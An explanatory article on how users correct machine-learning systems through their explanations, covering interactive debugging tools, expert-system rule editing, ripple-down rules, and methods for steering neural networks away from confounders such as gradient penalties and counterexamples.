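# How users correct AI systems through their explanations

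## What does it mean to correct a system through its explanation?

Some AI systems show a reason with each decision, such as the words that sent an email to a folder, the region of a photograph that counted towards "horse", or the steps a language model wrote before its answer. A user who corrects such a system through its explanation changes both the decision and the reason for it, or sometimes only the reason. The idea is part of interactive machine learning, the study of systems that users train as they use them. *Principles of Explanatory Debugging to Personalize Interactive Machine Learning* (Kulesza, Burnett and colleagues, 2015) sets out principles for explanatory debugging, in which the system explains its predictions to the user and the user explains corrections back. That work dealt with a simple text classifier. *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?* (Teso and Kersting, 2018)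 proposed a version called explanatory interactive learning for almost any kind of model, including neural networks.

Kulesza and colleagues motivate the approach with the example of Alice, an engineer who wants her mail program to sort incoming messages automatically. Mail from her colleague Bob should go to the sports folder if it mentions hockey, to the project folder if it concerns their current work, and otherwise to a folder named Bob. Programs usually learn such patterns from messages the user has moved into the right folders. But Alice has too little mail from Bob for that, and by the time she has enough, the hockey season may be over or the project may have changed.

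Suppose an email program puts a message from Bob about last night's match in the project folder, and Alice drags it to sports. The program now has the right folder for that message but no information about why it is right. The message contains Bob's name, the word "hockey", a greeting and a date, and any of these could be the reason. If the program learns to sort by sender, Bob's next note about a budget will go to sports as well. Now suppose the program also lists the words it uses for each folder, as Kulesza and colleagues' prototype EluciDebug does. Alice can then add "hockey" to the sports list and remove "Bob" without waiting for more mail.

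### The basic terms

Alice's program sorts messages using a model, which is a rule, usually with many adjustable numbers, that a computer has fitted to examples. Her model takes in a message and returns a folder. A feature is a single property of the input that the model can use, such as the word "hockey" or the sender's name. A label is the correct answer attached to an example, so Alice labels a message "sports" when she drags it to that folder.

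An explanation is whatever the system shows as the reason for a prediction. A local explanation covers one prediction ("sports, because of *hockey* and *playoffs*"). A global explanation covers the whole model, which for Alice would be the full list of words and weights for every folder. *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations* (Dasgupta and Frost, 2022) illustrates the difference with a decision tree, a model that reaches its answer through a chain of simple questions. A person can read the whole of a small tree, so the tree is its own global explanation. A large tree is too much to take in, but a person can still follow the path one case took through it, and that path is a local explanation.

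For images, the usual local explanation is a saliency map, which shows which parts of the input mattered. It might be bright over a horse's head and dark over the grass. The same method works on other kinds of input. *Leveraging explanations in interactive machine learning* (Teso, Alkan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a loan application, where the applicant's job, salary and age each get a score.

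A confounder is a feature that goes with the right answer in the training data but is not a reason for it. Bob's name is a confounder for the sports folder if all his messages so far happen to be about hockey. In *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020) found one in a well-known collection of photographs. Some of the horse pictures had a source tag in the bottom left corner, and their network had learned to use the tag to recognize horses.

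Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation describes what produced the decision. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) distinguishes it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can be plausible without being faithful. In an example from the survey *LLMs for Explainable AI* (2025), an explanation attributes the prediction "cat" to the animal's whiskers and tail, but the model relied on texture. Researchers can't observe a model's true reason directly, so they test faithfulness indirectly, and different tests can give conflicting results. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem.

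An explanation can also be true but incomplete. Kulesza and colleagues mention a model with 10,000 features that a designer explains as if it used only the ten most informative ones. The shorter explanation is easier to read, but Alice can't correct how the model uses the words it leaves out.

### The loop

*A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues, 2022) compares six methods of explanatory interactive learning and fits them all into one four-step loop.

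1. **Select.** Someone picks a case. Alice can pick a message that looks odd to her, or the program can pick one at random or by a strategy, such as taking the messages its model is least certain about.
2. **Explain.** The program shows the prediction together with a reason: "sports, because of *Bob*".
3. **Obtain.** The user returns the correct label and, where the reason is wrong, a correction of the reason: "sports, yes, but not because of *Bob*".
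4. **Revise.** The program changes the model to fit both. Then it takes another case, until the budget runs out or the model is good enough.

Without the explanations, this is active learning, an older method in which a system asks for labels on examples it chooses. Most of the technical difficulty is in the last step. A program that keeps a list of word weights can apply Alice's change directly to that list. A neural network has no entry for "Bob" to delete, so its trainers have to get the same effect in other ways, such as adding training examples or penalizing use of the marked feature.

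The first step, choosing which messages to ask about, affects which explanations Alice can correct. Teso and Kersting point out that active learning picks cases where the model is uncertain and probably wrong. But a model that relies on a strong confounder can be quite certain, and right. A program that asks only about messages it classifies with low confidence may therefore never show Alice the explanations she most needs to see.

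### Right for the wrong reasons

Teso and Kersting distinguish three cases that a user can meet in this loop. In the first, the model is right for the right reasons. It files a hockey message from Bob under sports because of the word "hockey", and Alice has nothing to correct. In the second, the model is wrong and files the message in the project folder. Alice then supplies the correct label, and Teso and Kersting ask for nothing more because they treat the explanation behind a wrong answer as wrong too. Alice might still want to act on the explanation, though. If the model did pick up "hockey" but gave it too little weight, she could fix the error directly by raising that weight. In the third case, the model is right for the wrong reasons. It files the message under sports because it comes from Bob.

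In that last case, a label doesn't help. Alice can confirm the folder, but the model already chose the right one, and as Friedrich and colleagues note, feedback on the label can correct a model only when its prediction was wrong. Confirming may even make the problem slightly worse. In a filter that counts words, another sports message containing both "Bob" and "hockey" strengthens the link between each word and sports.

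Take two rules, "sports if the message mentions hockey" and "sports if the message comes from Bob". If every message from Bob so far mentions hockey, and nobody else's does, the two rules sort all of Alice's messages identically. Both make zero errors, so counting errors can't favour either rule, and more messages of the same sort won't change that. A label can separate the rules only on a message where they disagree, such as a note from Bob about the budget, and Alice doesn't have one yet. Until such a message arrives, only correcting the reason helps. After that a label can help too, but the program may already have misfiled the message.

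Teso and Kersting built a set of small coloured images in which an image counted as positive if its four corners had the same colour, or if the three middle pixels of the top row all had different colours. The set contained only images where both rules held or neither did, so the labels could not show which rule was intended. Corrections to the pixels highlighted in the explanations pushed one of the two learners tested towards whichever rule the experimenters had chosen.

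A model that relies on a confounder can fail when the confounder is gone. In another test by Teso and Kersting, each picture of a garment had a small patch in a corner, whose shade depended on the label in the training data but was random in the test data. A neural network scored over 97% on the training data and 48% on the test data. Teso and Kersting then added one counterexample for every training image, a copy with the same label but a randomised patch, and the test score rose to 82%. A computer supplied these corrections without mistakes, so the result shows what perfect corrections can do but is little evidence of how well real users' corrections would work.

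Schramowski and colleagues encountered the problem in real research. They trained a network to tell diseased sugar beet leaves from healthy ones, using images that record many more wavelengths than an ordinary photograph. Its 99% accuracy was suspiciously high for such a hard task. Saliency maps showed that the network was using the agar, the jelly on which the leaf samples lay. Nothing in the labels indicated this. When the team replaced the background with neutral values, accuracy fell to 81% with one choice of values and to 50% with another, which is no better than guessing between two classes.

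### Answers and reasons in language models

With a language model, the correction usually enters as text in the conversation and doesn't change the model itself. It still matters whether the user only corrects the answer or also gives a reason. Ni (2026), in *Position Matters More Than Channel*, gave one model four-option exam questions that it answered correctly only some of the time. When the model's first answer was wrong and its reasoning remained in the conversation, a note giving only the right answer corrected it in 23.3% of cases, while a note that also explained the answer corrected it in 71.4%. When the earlier reasoning was not in view, the right answer alone was enough in 80.2%. Apparently, the model's written reasoning makes a wrong answer harder to correct, and an explanation corrects it more often than an assertion does. But false explanations can also mislead the model. With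 its correct reasoning in view, a false explanation made it abandon 20.5% of its right answers, compared with 1.9% for a note giving only a wrong answer.

Telling a model only that it is wrong can do more harm than saying nothing. In *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026), models that were told they were wrong, whether or not they were, abandoned 22–32% of their correct answers and fixed about 6% of their wrong ones. More specific feedback works better. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) planted errors in answers and had a small model revise them. It fixed 49% with no feedback, 60% when told that a problem existed, 66% when told what the problem was, and 81% when told how to fix it. A larger model fixed 86% without feedback, so it had less to gain.

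### Debugging and personalising

Correcting a system can mean debugging it, which brings it closer to the facts, or personalising it, which brings it closer to what a user wants. A biologist who corrects the network in the leaf experiment is debugging it, and can be mistaken, because whether a fungus has infected a leaf is a fact. Alice is personalising her mail system when she corrects where it puts Bob's hockey messages. The choice of folder is hers, and no further evidence could show that it is wrong. The literature doesn't always distinguish the two terms. Kulesza and colleagues call personalising "an end-user debugging problem" because the user is trying to get fine-grained control over what the system has learned to do. In *Deep Interaction* (2026), a method for editing a language model's reasoning, users change steps that contain obvious errors as well as steps that merely differ from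 what they expected.

The distinction determines who else should get the correction. Don-Yehiya and colleagues describe a user who asks for a pasta recipe and then says that it should be vegan. That correction suits this user but would be wrong to apply to everyone who asks for a pasta recipe. They used a language model to sort feedback from real conversations, and it classified 47.9% as feedback that should apply to all future users with the same question.

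Alice decides which folder is right for a message, but she can be wrong about which words will get it there. If she adds "goal" to the sports list and her project mail often mentions goals, she has introduced an ordinary bug while personalising the system, because project messages can now end up in the sports folder.

### What has to go right

For a correction to work, the user must see the flaw and be able to express the fix, and the fix must change the decision and apply to the right later cases. Each of these conditions can fail while the others hold.

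An unfaithful explanation can hide the flaw. If the program displays "hockey" but actually relies on Bob's name, Alice sees nothing to repair. Friedrich and colleagues found that one common type of saliency map didn't mark a patch planted in the corner of the image, even though the network relied on it. Even a faithful explanation helps only if Alice reads it, and she has little reason to do so when the message is filed correctly.

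Users can only express a correction in a vocabulary that the model shares. *Power to the People* (Amershi, Cakmak and colleagues) describes a study in which people could ask a text classifier why it had chosen a topic and then adjust the explanation, for instance by tying the word "job" to résumés more than to news. Most participants made their classifiers considerably more accurate, but they had trouble choosing which of thousands of words to change. Alice has a further difficulty because her rule is ordered (hockey first, then the project, then Bob), and a list of word weights can't express an order. She can only imitate one by giving "hockey" a very large weight.

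A clear correction may still fail to change the decision in the way the user meant. In Teso and Kersting's test on coloured images, corrections changed a learner that favours rules with few features, but the same corrections hardly changed one that spreads its weight over many. The model may also replace one bad reason with another. After Friedrich and colleagues trained a network to ignore coloured patches in medical images, its saliency maps highlighted the images' dark corners, a confounder they hadn't known about.

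A correction also has a scope, which is the set of future cases it applies to. Alice wants Bob's name to stop counting towards sports. If the program deletes the name from the whole model, the Bob folder stops working. Its later predictions won't improve, though, if it only remembers that one message. Participants in the study that Amershi and colleagues describe also had trouble telling how a change to one word would alter predictions for messages that seemed unrelated. Scope also changes over time. When the office pool moves on to baseball in the spring, Bob's messages about it will go to the Bob folder until Alice adds a word for them.

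## What can users change when the whole model can be shown?

Some models are simple enough that a user can directly change the part that went wrong, as Alice does with her lists of words. Early examples are the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which reasoned with if-then rules that specialists supplied. A specialist could read the rule that explained an answer and then fix the rules directly.

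### Tracing a wrong diagnosis to a missing rule

MYCIN was an expert system that took in a patient's details, listed the bacteria probably responsible for an infection and recommended antibiotics. *Interactive Transfer of Expertise* (Davis, 1979) describes TEIRESIAS, a companion program designed to let physicians find and repair faults in MYCIN's rules without a programmer.

Davis prints a session from December 1975 in which MYCIN attributed a blood infection to *E. coli* and *Pseudomonas aeruginosa*. The expert rejected *Pseudomonas* and entered two other bacteria that MYCIN should have listed. TEIRESIAS then displayed the rule behind the *Pseudomonas* result. The rule applied to any organism of unknown family with a certain shape, reaction to staining and use of oxygen, and it gave *Pseudomonas* weak support, 0.3 on a scale that ends at 1. The expert approved the rule but indicated that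 MYCIN should have identified the organism's family as Enterobacteriaceae, which includes *E. coli*. TEIRESIAS displayed the two rules that might have established this and marked the condition that had failed in each. The expert approved both rules, so a rule had to be missing.

The expert typed the new rule in English: if bacteria have infected the blood and the sample comes from a normally sterile part of the body, there is strong evidence (0.8) for Enterobacteriaceae. TEIRESIAS translated the rule into code and back into English, wrongly at first, and the expert fixed the wording with a few commands. The program also kept statistics on what usually appeared in rules about each topic. Similar rules tended to include the place where the organism had entered the body, so TEIRESIAS proposed a condition for that too, and the expert accepted it. When MYCIN ran the case again, the new rule had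 fixed three errors: *Pseudomonas* was gone, and the two missing bacteria had appeared because another rule could now infer them from the family.

The demonstration was easy because Davis had created the fault himself by deleting a rule, and he was also the expert who put it back. *Knowledge Engineering*, a chapter in the MYCIN project's own account of its work, describes TEIRESIAS as a successful experiment but reports that the project's infectious disease specialists never used the whole program routinely. MYCIN itself never reached the hospital wards, according to the closing chapter, *Major Lessons from This Work*.

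Still, the session shows why it helps to correct a system in the middle of a mistake. Davis points out that a question like "What should I know about the patient?" is hard to answer. A specialist who can see a wrong answer, the facts of the case and every rule involved has the much narrower task of identifying what they know that is missing from the program. They may never have put that knowledge into words before.

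A readable rule can still have effects that are hard to foresee. Some experts writing rules for MYCIN wanted to see similar rules before deciding how strong to make a new one, and sometimes they needed to know how the program would use it. The team had assumed that experts could write a rule without looking at the others or learning how the program combined them. TEIRESIAS reran only the current case, and Davis had considered only briefly how a new rule would affect the rest. The team ran batches of old cases overnight to look for problems that new rules had caused.

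### Corrections that apply only in context

Ripple-down rules let people add a correction without disturbing existing rules. Richards (2009), in *Two decades of Ripple Down Rules research*, traces them to Garvan ES1, an expert system that added clinical comments to laboratory reports for general practitioners. Its developers revised it continuously from 1984 until at least 1989, and the work frustrated them. Compton and Jansen, who proposed the new method, argued that experts justify a conclusion to fit the case in front of them rather than explain how they reached it. A program that treats this justification as a general rule will apply it to cases the expert never had in mind.

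In the method's purer forms, when an expert rejects a conclusion, the program adds an exception beneath the rule that produced it and never changes or deletes a rule. The program also stores the case that prompted the exception. The expert has to choose a feature that distinguishes this case from the one stored with the faulty rule.

Richards illustrates this with animals. Suppose the program has stored a frog and a leopard, and has two rules. If an animal croaks, it is a frog. Otherwise, if it has black spots, it is a leopard. The next animal is a toad, which croaks, has black spots and short back legs, and breeds in water. The program classifies it as a frog because the croaking rule applies, so the spots are never checked. The expert enters "toad" and has to give a reason that distinguishes it from the stored frog. The frog also croaks and breeds in water, so the expert chooses short back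 legs. The program adds "if it has short back legs, it is a toad" as an exception to the frog rule, and stores the toad with it. Because the exception is checked only for animals that croak, a short-legged animal that growls gets the same answer as before. The original frog is still classified as a frog.

Alice's rule about Bob's mail, which a list of word weights can't express, fits this structure. She starts with "if the message is from Bob, use the Bob folder". When a hockey message is misfiled, she adds an exception for hockey. Later she adds one for the project, which the program checks only if the hockey exception doesn't apply. Hockey messages from other people are unaffected. The order in which mistakes appear matters, though. If the project exception comes first, Alice will eventually have to enter "hockey" twice, once for messages that mention the project and once for messages that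 don't. Local corrections preserve the old answers, but users may have to repeat them elsewhere.

Later versions allow several conclusions for one case. Preston, Compton and colleagues demonstrate one in *An Implementation of Multiple Classification Ripple Down Rules*, using made-up weather data. The program recommends a raincoat because rainfall is high. The user would rather take shorts and an umbrella, since the day is hot and there is little wind, so the user blocks the raincoat on hot days and adds an umbrella rule for low wind. Either change could also affect earlier cases, so the program looks for stored cases that a new rule would apply to. If it finds one, it displays the case, and the user either adds a condition to exclude it or accepts the new conclusion there too. Preston and colleagues report that experts usually have a precise enough rule after seeing two or three such cases.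 The check covers only stored cases, so a new rule can still give a wrong conclusion for a case nobody has corrected before.

Pathologists have used ripple-down rules for decades. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules*, an appendix to a book on the method, describes PEIRS, a system that wrote comments on laboratory results at St Vincent's Hospital in Sydney from 1991 to 1995. A trainee in chemical pathology built it up to about 2,000 rules, roughly 200 of them before it went into routine use. The laboratory issued about 500 reports a day, about 100 of them with comments, which a pathologist checked. PEIRS ended when the hospital installed a new information system that couldn't exchange cases with it.

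Pacific Knowledge Systems, founded by members of the same group, sells laboratories a successor system. The largest rule base among its customers has about 16,000 rules, and a pathologist typically takes a minute or two to add one. In a system that grew to 3,000 rules over eight years, users spent about 28 hours adding rules in the first year and about 10 hours or less in each later year. *Experience with long-term knowledge acquisition* (Compton, Peters and colleagues, 2011) reports from the company's logs that adding a rule stays fast however large or old the rule base is. The work is quick because a pathologist who objects to a comment has usually already spotted the result that makes it wrong, and only has to select it.

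Most of these figures come from the company, in which Compton has a small shareholding, and they measure speed and use more than accuracy. *Industrial Applications of Ripple-Down Rules* does mention one comparison of accuracy, in which researchers at IBM cleaned up Indian street addresses with ripple-down rules, a commercial tool and two kinds of learned model. All performed similarly on addresses from the region that had supplied the training data. On addresses from the whole country, the rules did much better, presumably because the people who wrote them knew what an address should look like.

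A pathologist can correct one of 16,000 rules without reading them all, by working with the current case, the stored case and the differences between them. The program that Preston and colleagues describe has a screen for browsing the rules, mainly for curious users. The expert using PEIRS tended to look up why a mistake had happened, even though adding a rule didn't require it.

### Changing the weight of a word

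Ripple-down rules contain only what experts have put into them. EluciDebug, the email prototype, starts with a model learned from data and lets users change the model's numbers. *Explanatory Debugging* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2010) had proposed the general idea five years earlier. The later work added seven principles, each of which shaped the prototype.

| Principle | Reason for it | What EluciDebug does |
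|---|---|---|
| Be sound | Users control a system better when they understand it correctly | Shows every word that affected a prediction, sized by its influence, and the effect of folder size |
| Be complete | In earlier research, people understood a system best when they had the fullest explanations | Lists all the words the model can use, including those absent from the current message |
| Don't overwhelm | Users have limited attention | Starts with only ten words |
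| Be actionable | People ignore explanations they can't use | Lets users add and remove words, and drag a bar to change a word's importance |
| Be reversible | A correction can make predictions worse | Has an undo button with no limit |
| Always honour feedback | People stop correcting a system that seems to ignore them | Stops a correction from fading as more mail arrives |
| Show small changes | Users need to see what each correction did | Puts arrows beside changed numbers and a grey background behind messages that switched folder |

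It is hard to make an explanation complete without overwhelming the user. Kulesza and colleagues resolved this by shrinking the model instead of simplifying its explanation. EluciDebug picks the ten words that best separate the folders and uses no others unless the user adds them. In trials without users, accuracy didn't improve as the number of words rose from 10 to 50.

The model is a naive Bayes classifier, which scores each folder by multiplying probabilities. It starts with the folder's share of all labelled messages and multiplies that by the probability of each word in the message, given that folder. A word that occurs twice counts twice. The folder with the highest score wins. For a word w and a folder c, the probability is

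Pr(w | c) = (p + F) / (sum of p + sum of F)

Here F is the number of times the word occurs in the folder's labelled messages, and the sums run over all the words the model uses. The number p is a count of imaginary extra occurrences. Programmers normally set it to 1 for every word, so that a word missing from a folder doesn't get a probability of zero and make the whole product zero. EluciDebug lets the user set p.

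Suppose the model uses ten words, which together occur 90 times in the hockey folder and 90 times in the baseball folder. The word "stanley", as in hockey's Stanley Cup, occurs once in each. With every p at 1, its probability in either folder is (1 + 1) / (10 + 90), or 0.02, so the word doesn't help tell the folders apart. A user who knows about the Stanley Cup drags its hockey bar upwards, which raises p from 1 to 10. The hockey probability becomes (10 + 1) / (19 + 90), or about 0.10, which is about five times the baseball value. If the folders are the same size and a message contains "stanley" once and none of the other nine words, the chance of hockey goes from 50% to about 83%.

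Even in a model this simple, changing one word also slightly affects the others. The denominator for hockey has grown from 100 to 109, so each of the other nine words is now about 8% less probable in that folder. A word that was evenly balanced between the sports now leans slightly towards baseball.

A fixed p would also lose its influence as mail accumulated. If every count in the hockey folder grew tenfold, the probability of "stanley" would be (10 + 10) / (19 + 900), or about 0.02 again. EluciDebug prevents this by raising the imaginary counts in proportion to the real ones. The probability is then (100 + 10) / (190 + 900), still about 0.10. This preserves the influence of the user's knowledge of hockey, but it would also preserve the influence of a mistaken idea about a word.

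### What happened when people used it

Kulesza and colleagues tested EluciDebug with 77 people who had little or no programming experience. Each had 30 minutes to make the program as accurate as possible at sorting messages from two online discussion groups, one on hockey and one on baseball. The program began with five labelled messages for each sport, and another 1,185 were unlabelled. Forty people had the full version, while the other 37 had a version without explanations, in which they could only label messages.

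On average, the people with explanations added 34.5 words to the word list, removed 8.2 (including 7.4 of the original ten) and adjusted 18.3. They labelled 47 messages, compared with 182 in the other group. Their classifiers were better, with an average F1 score of 0.85 against 0.77. F1 combines the share of messages put in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program finds, and a perfect score is 1. Each label or word change they made raised the score about twice as much as each action in the other group.

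However, ten words is very few for a text classifier. Kulesza and colleagues later retrained everyone's classifier on the same labels, but with every word in the labelled messages as a feature, and the order of the groups reversed.

| Group | Average messages labelled | F1 with the short word list | F1 with all words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 182 | 0.77 | 0.94 |
| Explanations and labels | 47 | 0.85 | 0.87 |

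When the classifiers were retrained without the short word list, the people who only labelled had the better ones, because they had provided about four times as many labels. Their 182 labels produced a score of 0.94, up from 0.77 with the list. The people who had edited their lists scored 0.87 from their 47 labels alone, slightly above the 0.85 they had reached with the edited lists, even though retraining didn't use their edits. The model that was small enough to show was therefore a weak one, and part of what users achieved by editing the word list was to make up for its shortness.

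Explanations had the greatest advantage when users had given little feedback. At equal numbers of actions, the labels-only group never did better than the explanation group, even with all words included. Kulesza and colleagues suggest that people with explanations usually chose more useful messages to label. That would help Alice, who has only a few messages from Bob. Someone with a thousand messages and a quick way to label them may do better by labelling, and Kulesza and colleagues propose combining the two approaches. They also noticed that the word tools seemed to put people off labelling, and three people in the explanation group labelled no messages.

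The group with explanations also understood the program better. In a test afterwards, participants saw three short messages that a similar program had supposedly learned from, and had to explain how it would sort twelve others. The group with explanations averaged 15.8 out of 24, and the other group averaged 10.4. About three quarters of the gap came from words with no obvious link to a topic that influence the program because they occur in its training messages. On those, the scores were 6.8 and 2.8 out of 8. The comparison isn't quite even, since the group with explanations had a list of the program's important words during the test. People who understood the program better tended to build better classifiers, but the correlation was weak (0.28).

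One of EluciDebug's explanations, a bar chart of folder sizes, failed. It was included because a naive Bayes classifier favours the larger folder when the words don't clearly point to either one. People who had seen the chart averaged only 1.8 out of 8 on questions about this, and most people got none right, whether or not they had seen it. The chart was accurate and always on screen, so either people didn't look at it or it didn't show what they needed to know.

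### Editing curves and columns

Numerical data need a different kind of editor. A generalized additive model has a separate curve for each feature and adds up their values, so a patient's risk score might be the sum of a number from the age curve, another from the blood pressure curve, and so on. GAM Changer displays these curves and lets clinicians redraw them. Suppose the age curve drops after 100 because the few patients that old in the training data happened to survive. A clinician who finds this implausible can flatten the drop, which changes the curve for every patient over 100, whatever their other readings. This edit has a much wider scope than a ripple-down exception and suits errors that concern the feature as a whole.

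Users can also change what a program learns from instead of changing the finished model. In Query-by-Browsing, a database tool, the user marks some records as wanted and others as unwanted, and the program works out a query that separates them. *Query-by-Browsing has user explanations* (Dix, 2025) describes a new version in which users can also indicate which information matters. The program shows its query as a decision tree or in SQL, the standard language for databases. A user might see, for example, that the program selected a record because the name was "Tom", when the user wanted it because of the person's wage. The user can then mark the wage column as important or tell the program to ignore the name column.

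The program builds its tree from the top down. At each branch, it scores the possible questions by how well they separate wanted from unwanted records. It leaves out ignored columns and multiplies the scores of important ones by a fixed factor, which makes it more likely to choose them. Users can also mark a single cell, such as a name, to show that it matters less for that record. This lowers the column's score rather than excluding the column, and the reduction depends on the share of records below that branch with such marks. A single mark therefore has almost no effect near the top of the tree, where the record is one of many, but a much larger effect close to the decision about that record.

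A local correction therefore has mostly local effects, as in ripple-down rules. But earlier answers don't have the same protection, because the program builds a new tree after each change and other branches may change too. Dix also warns that the program can't always follow the user's preferences. The work so far is a demonstration, with no figures on how well people do with it.

### Why the models stay small

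The most obvious limit is how much a user can read. Kulesza and colleagues set a maximum of 50 words for a user to face, while an ordinary text classifier uses thousands. Ripple-down rules avoid this limit because the expert looks at only a few cases for each correction, but the expert doesn't see the model as a whole. That works in pathology, where the expert knows the right comment and only needs to separate one patient from another. It would help less in finding a confounder that affects thousands of decisions, all of them correct so far.

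The parts of the model also have to work more or less separately. In a naive Bayes classifier, each word multiplies the score by its own factor, and in an additive model, each curve adds its own amount, so a user can predict roughly what a change will do. The MYCIN team found that such predictions were becoming difficult with a few hundred rules that fed into one another.

*Major Lessons from This Work* describes a trade-off in which representations that are easier to explain and edit can express less. MYCIN's rules all had the same form, so a physician reading that one fact was evidence for another could not tell from the rule whether the link was a cause, a definition, a rule of thumb or a coincidence in one hospital's records. EluciDebug's word list has the same drawback. "Stanley" and "Bob" can have equal weights even though only one of them is a reason, and the user has to know which.

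Finally, the features must mean something to the user. Davis thought the approach suited medical or financial advice, where specialists can state distinct principles, but not tasks in speech or scene recognition that depend on processing raw signals. A pathologist can explain why a hormone level matters, but nobody can explain why the brightness of one pixel in a photograph does, so a list of every pixel's weight would give the user nothing to correct.

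## How does a corrected explanation change a neural network?

A neural network's response to a patch in a photograph depends on thousands or millions of weights, the adjustable numbers inside it. The same weights affect how it handles everything else, so a user can't simply delete the patch the way Alice deletes a word. Training sets the weights by lowering a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers move away from the labels. A correction can therefore add a term to the loss or examples to the training data.

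*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) illustrates confounders with photographs of land birds and water birds, which a network can tell apart by the bird or by the water behind it. Networks tend to use whichever feature is easier to learn or less noisy, which may well be the water. Some confounders exist in the world. Water birds do spend more time near water, so a network that stops using the water loses a clue that is usually right. Other confounders come from how people collected the data. For instance, if only the pictures of water birds carry a photographer's signature, a network loses nothing of value when it stops using the signature.

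A model with two weights can show what a correction does. Let x1 be a real feature, such as the shape of the bird, and x2 a confounder, such as the background. In the training data, both are 1 for every water bird and −1 for every land bird, and the score w1·x1 + w2·x2 should be 2 for water birds and −2 for land birds. Any two weights that add up to 2 fit the data perfectly. Training usually favours small weights, and the sum of their squares is smallest when both are 1. With those weights, a water bird on land (x1 = 1, x2 = −1) scores 0, which favours neither class.

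### Penalising the wrong region

Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2017), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, measure how much a network relies on a pixel by its input gradient, which is how fast the output changes when the pixel gets slightly brighter. The user marks the irrelevant pixels, and training then penalises large gradients there. The full loss is

loss = −Σ y log ŷ + λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² + λ₂ Σ θ²

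- −Σ y log ŷ is the ordinary loss for wrong answers. The label y is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, and ŷ is the probability the network gives each class. The less probability the correct class gets, the larger the loss.
- λ₁ Σ (A · ∂(Σ log ŷ)/∂x)² is the penalty for wrong reasons. A is 1 for a pixel that the user marked in that image and 0 for any other, so unmarked pixels drop out. The rest of the bracket is the gradient, which is the change in the log probabilities, summed over the classes, for a small change in the pixel x. Squaring it makes increases and decreases count alike.
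- λ₂ Σ θ² discourages large weights, here called θ. The numbers λ₁ and λ₂ set the strength of the two penalties.

In the two-weight model, the gradient of the score with respect to the background is w2. With a penalty of 8 times the square of this gradient, training minimises w1² + w2² + 8·w2², and the weights must still add up to 2. This gives a weight of 1.8 for the bird and 0.2 for the background, so a water bird on land now scores 1.6 instead of 0.

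The background keeps a little influence because the penalty discourages the network from using it but doesn't forbid it. Ross and colleagues wanted this because people's marks can be imprecise. They also considered the opposite approach of making the gradients large in the relevant region, but gradients should be small even there when the network's prediction is confident, and nobody knows in advance how large they should be.

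Choosing λ₁ is difficult because trainers normally try several values and keep the one that does best on held-out examples, which usually contain the same confounder. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ₁ until the penalty is about as large as the loss for wrong answers. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but a much larger value reduced the network's accuracy to the level of random guessing.

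Ross and colleagues ran their main test on handwritten digits with the same kind of misleading patch in one corner. Teso and Kersting later modelled their garment pictures on it. A network scored 99.6% in training but 55% on the test images. When the patches were marked in every training image, it scored 96%, the same as on ordinary digits. In another test, Ross and colleagues attached measurements of iris flowers to medical data on breast tumours. A network scored 92% on this mixture but 81% once the flower measurements were removed. With the penalty, it scored almost the same with and without them.

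Marking a small share of the training images may be enough to change which rule a network learns. The coloured images that Teso and Kersting later reused could be classified by either of two rules, and without any marks the network always learned the one about the corners. Marking the corners as irrelevant in about 1,000 images, or 5% of the data, made it learn the other rule instead. Fifty marked images were enough if every training batch included some of them.

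Ross and colleagues also describe a version for users who can't say in advance what is irrelevant. A program trains one network, marks the features it used most, trains another to avoid them, and repeats the process. An expert can then compare the networks and choose the one that relies on the most sensible features. On the digits, the second network avoided the patches well enough to match the ordinary score, though some later ones went back to using them.

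### Adding counterexamples

Teso and Kersting's method, CAIPI, changes the training data and leaves the loss function unchanged. It works with any method that explains individual predictions, and it carries out the four steps of the loop as follows.

1. Select an unlabelled example, usually one that the model is unsure about.
2. Explain the prediction. Teso and Kersting use LIME, a program that changes parts of the example at random, records how the prediction responds, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The parts with the largest weights make up the explanation.
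3. Obtain the correct label from the user, who also marks any part that the explanation wrongly presents as relevant.
4. Revise the model. For each marked part, make one or more copies of the example with the same label. In each copy, replace the marked part with a random value, a different possible value, or the value from another example of the same class. Then add the example and its copies to the training data and retrain.

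If Alice marks "Bob" in a hockey message, the program can add copies of the message with different senders, all labelled "sports". Taking the sender from another sports message wouldn't help, because Bob sent all of those too.

For the two-weight model, the counterexample is the same water bird with land behind it. It must also score 2, so the weights must satisfy w1 − w2 = 2 as well as w1 + w2 = 2. Only w1 = 2 and w2 = 0 satisfy both equations, so the background no longer affects the score. Real networks, however, have enough weights to fit the counterexamples and still use the confounder in other images.

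On the garment pictures, the gradient penalty reached a test score of 85%, compared with 82% for CAIPI with one counterexample per image. CAIPI overtook the penalty when it used more counterexamples per image. Teso and Kersting also tried a variant on posts from an atheist and a Christian discussion group, where corrections steadily improved the choice of words in the explanations.

Here too, a program supplied perfect corrections. The only people in the study were 17 students, who filled in a questionnaire about trust but didn't correct anything.

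### Rewarding the right region

A user can also point to what the network should have used. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) applied this idea to networks that answer questions about pictures. Such a network may answer "yellow" whenever it is asked what colour the bananas are, even if the ones in the picture are green, because that answer was usually right in training.

The HINT method uses maps that people made by sharpening parts of a blurred picture until they could answer a question about it. It divides the picture into regions and ranks them by how much people sharpened each one. It also ranks them by how strongly each affects the network's score for the correct answer, measured with gradients. For each pair of regions that the rankings order differently, HINT adds the difference between the two regions' gradient scores to the ordinary loss for wrong answers.

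A ranking constrains a model only weakly. With weights of 1 and 1, the two-weight model already satisfies the requirement that the background not rank above the bird, even though the background has half the influence.

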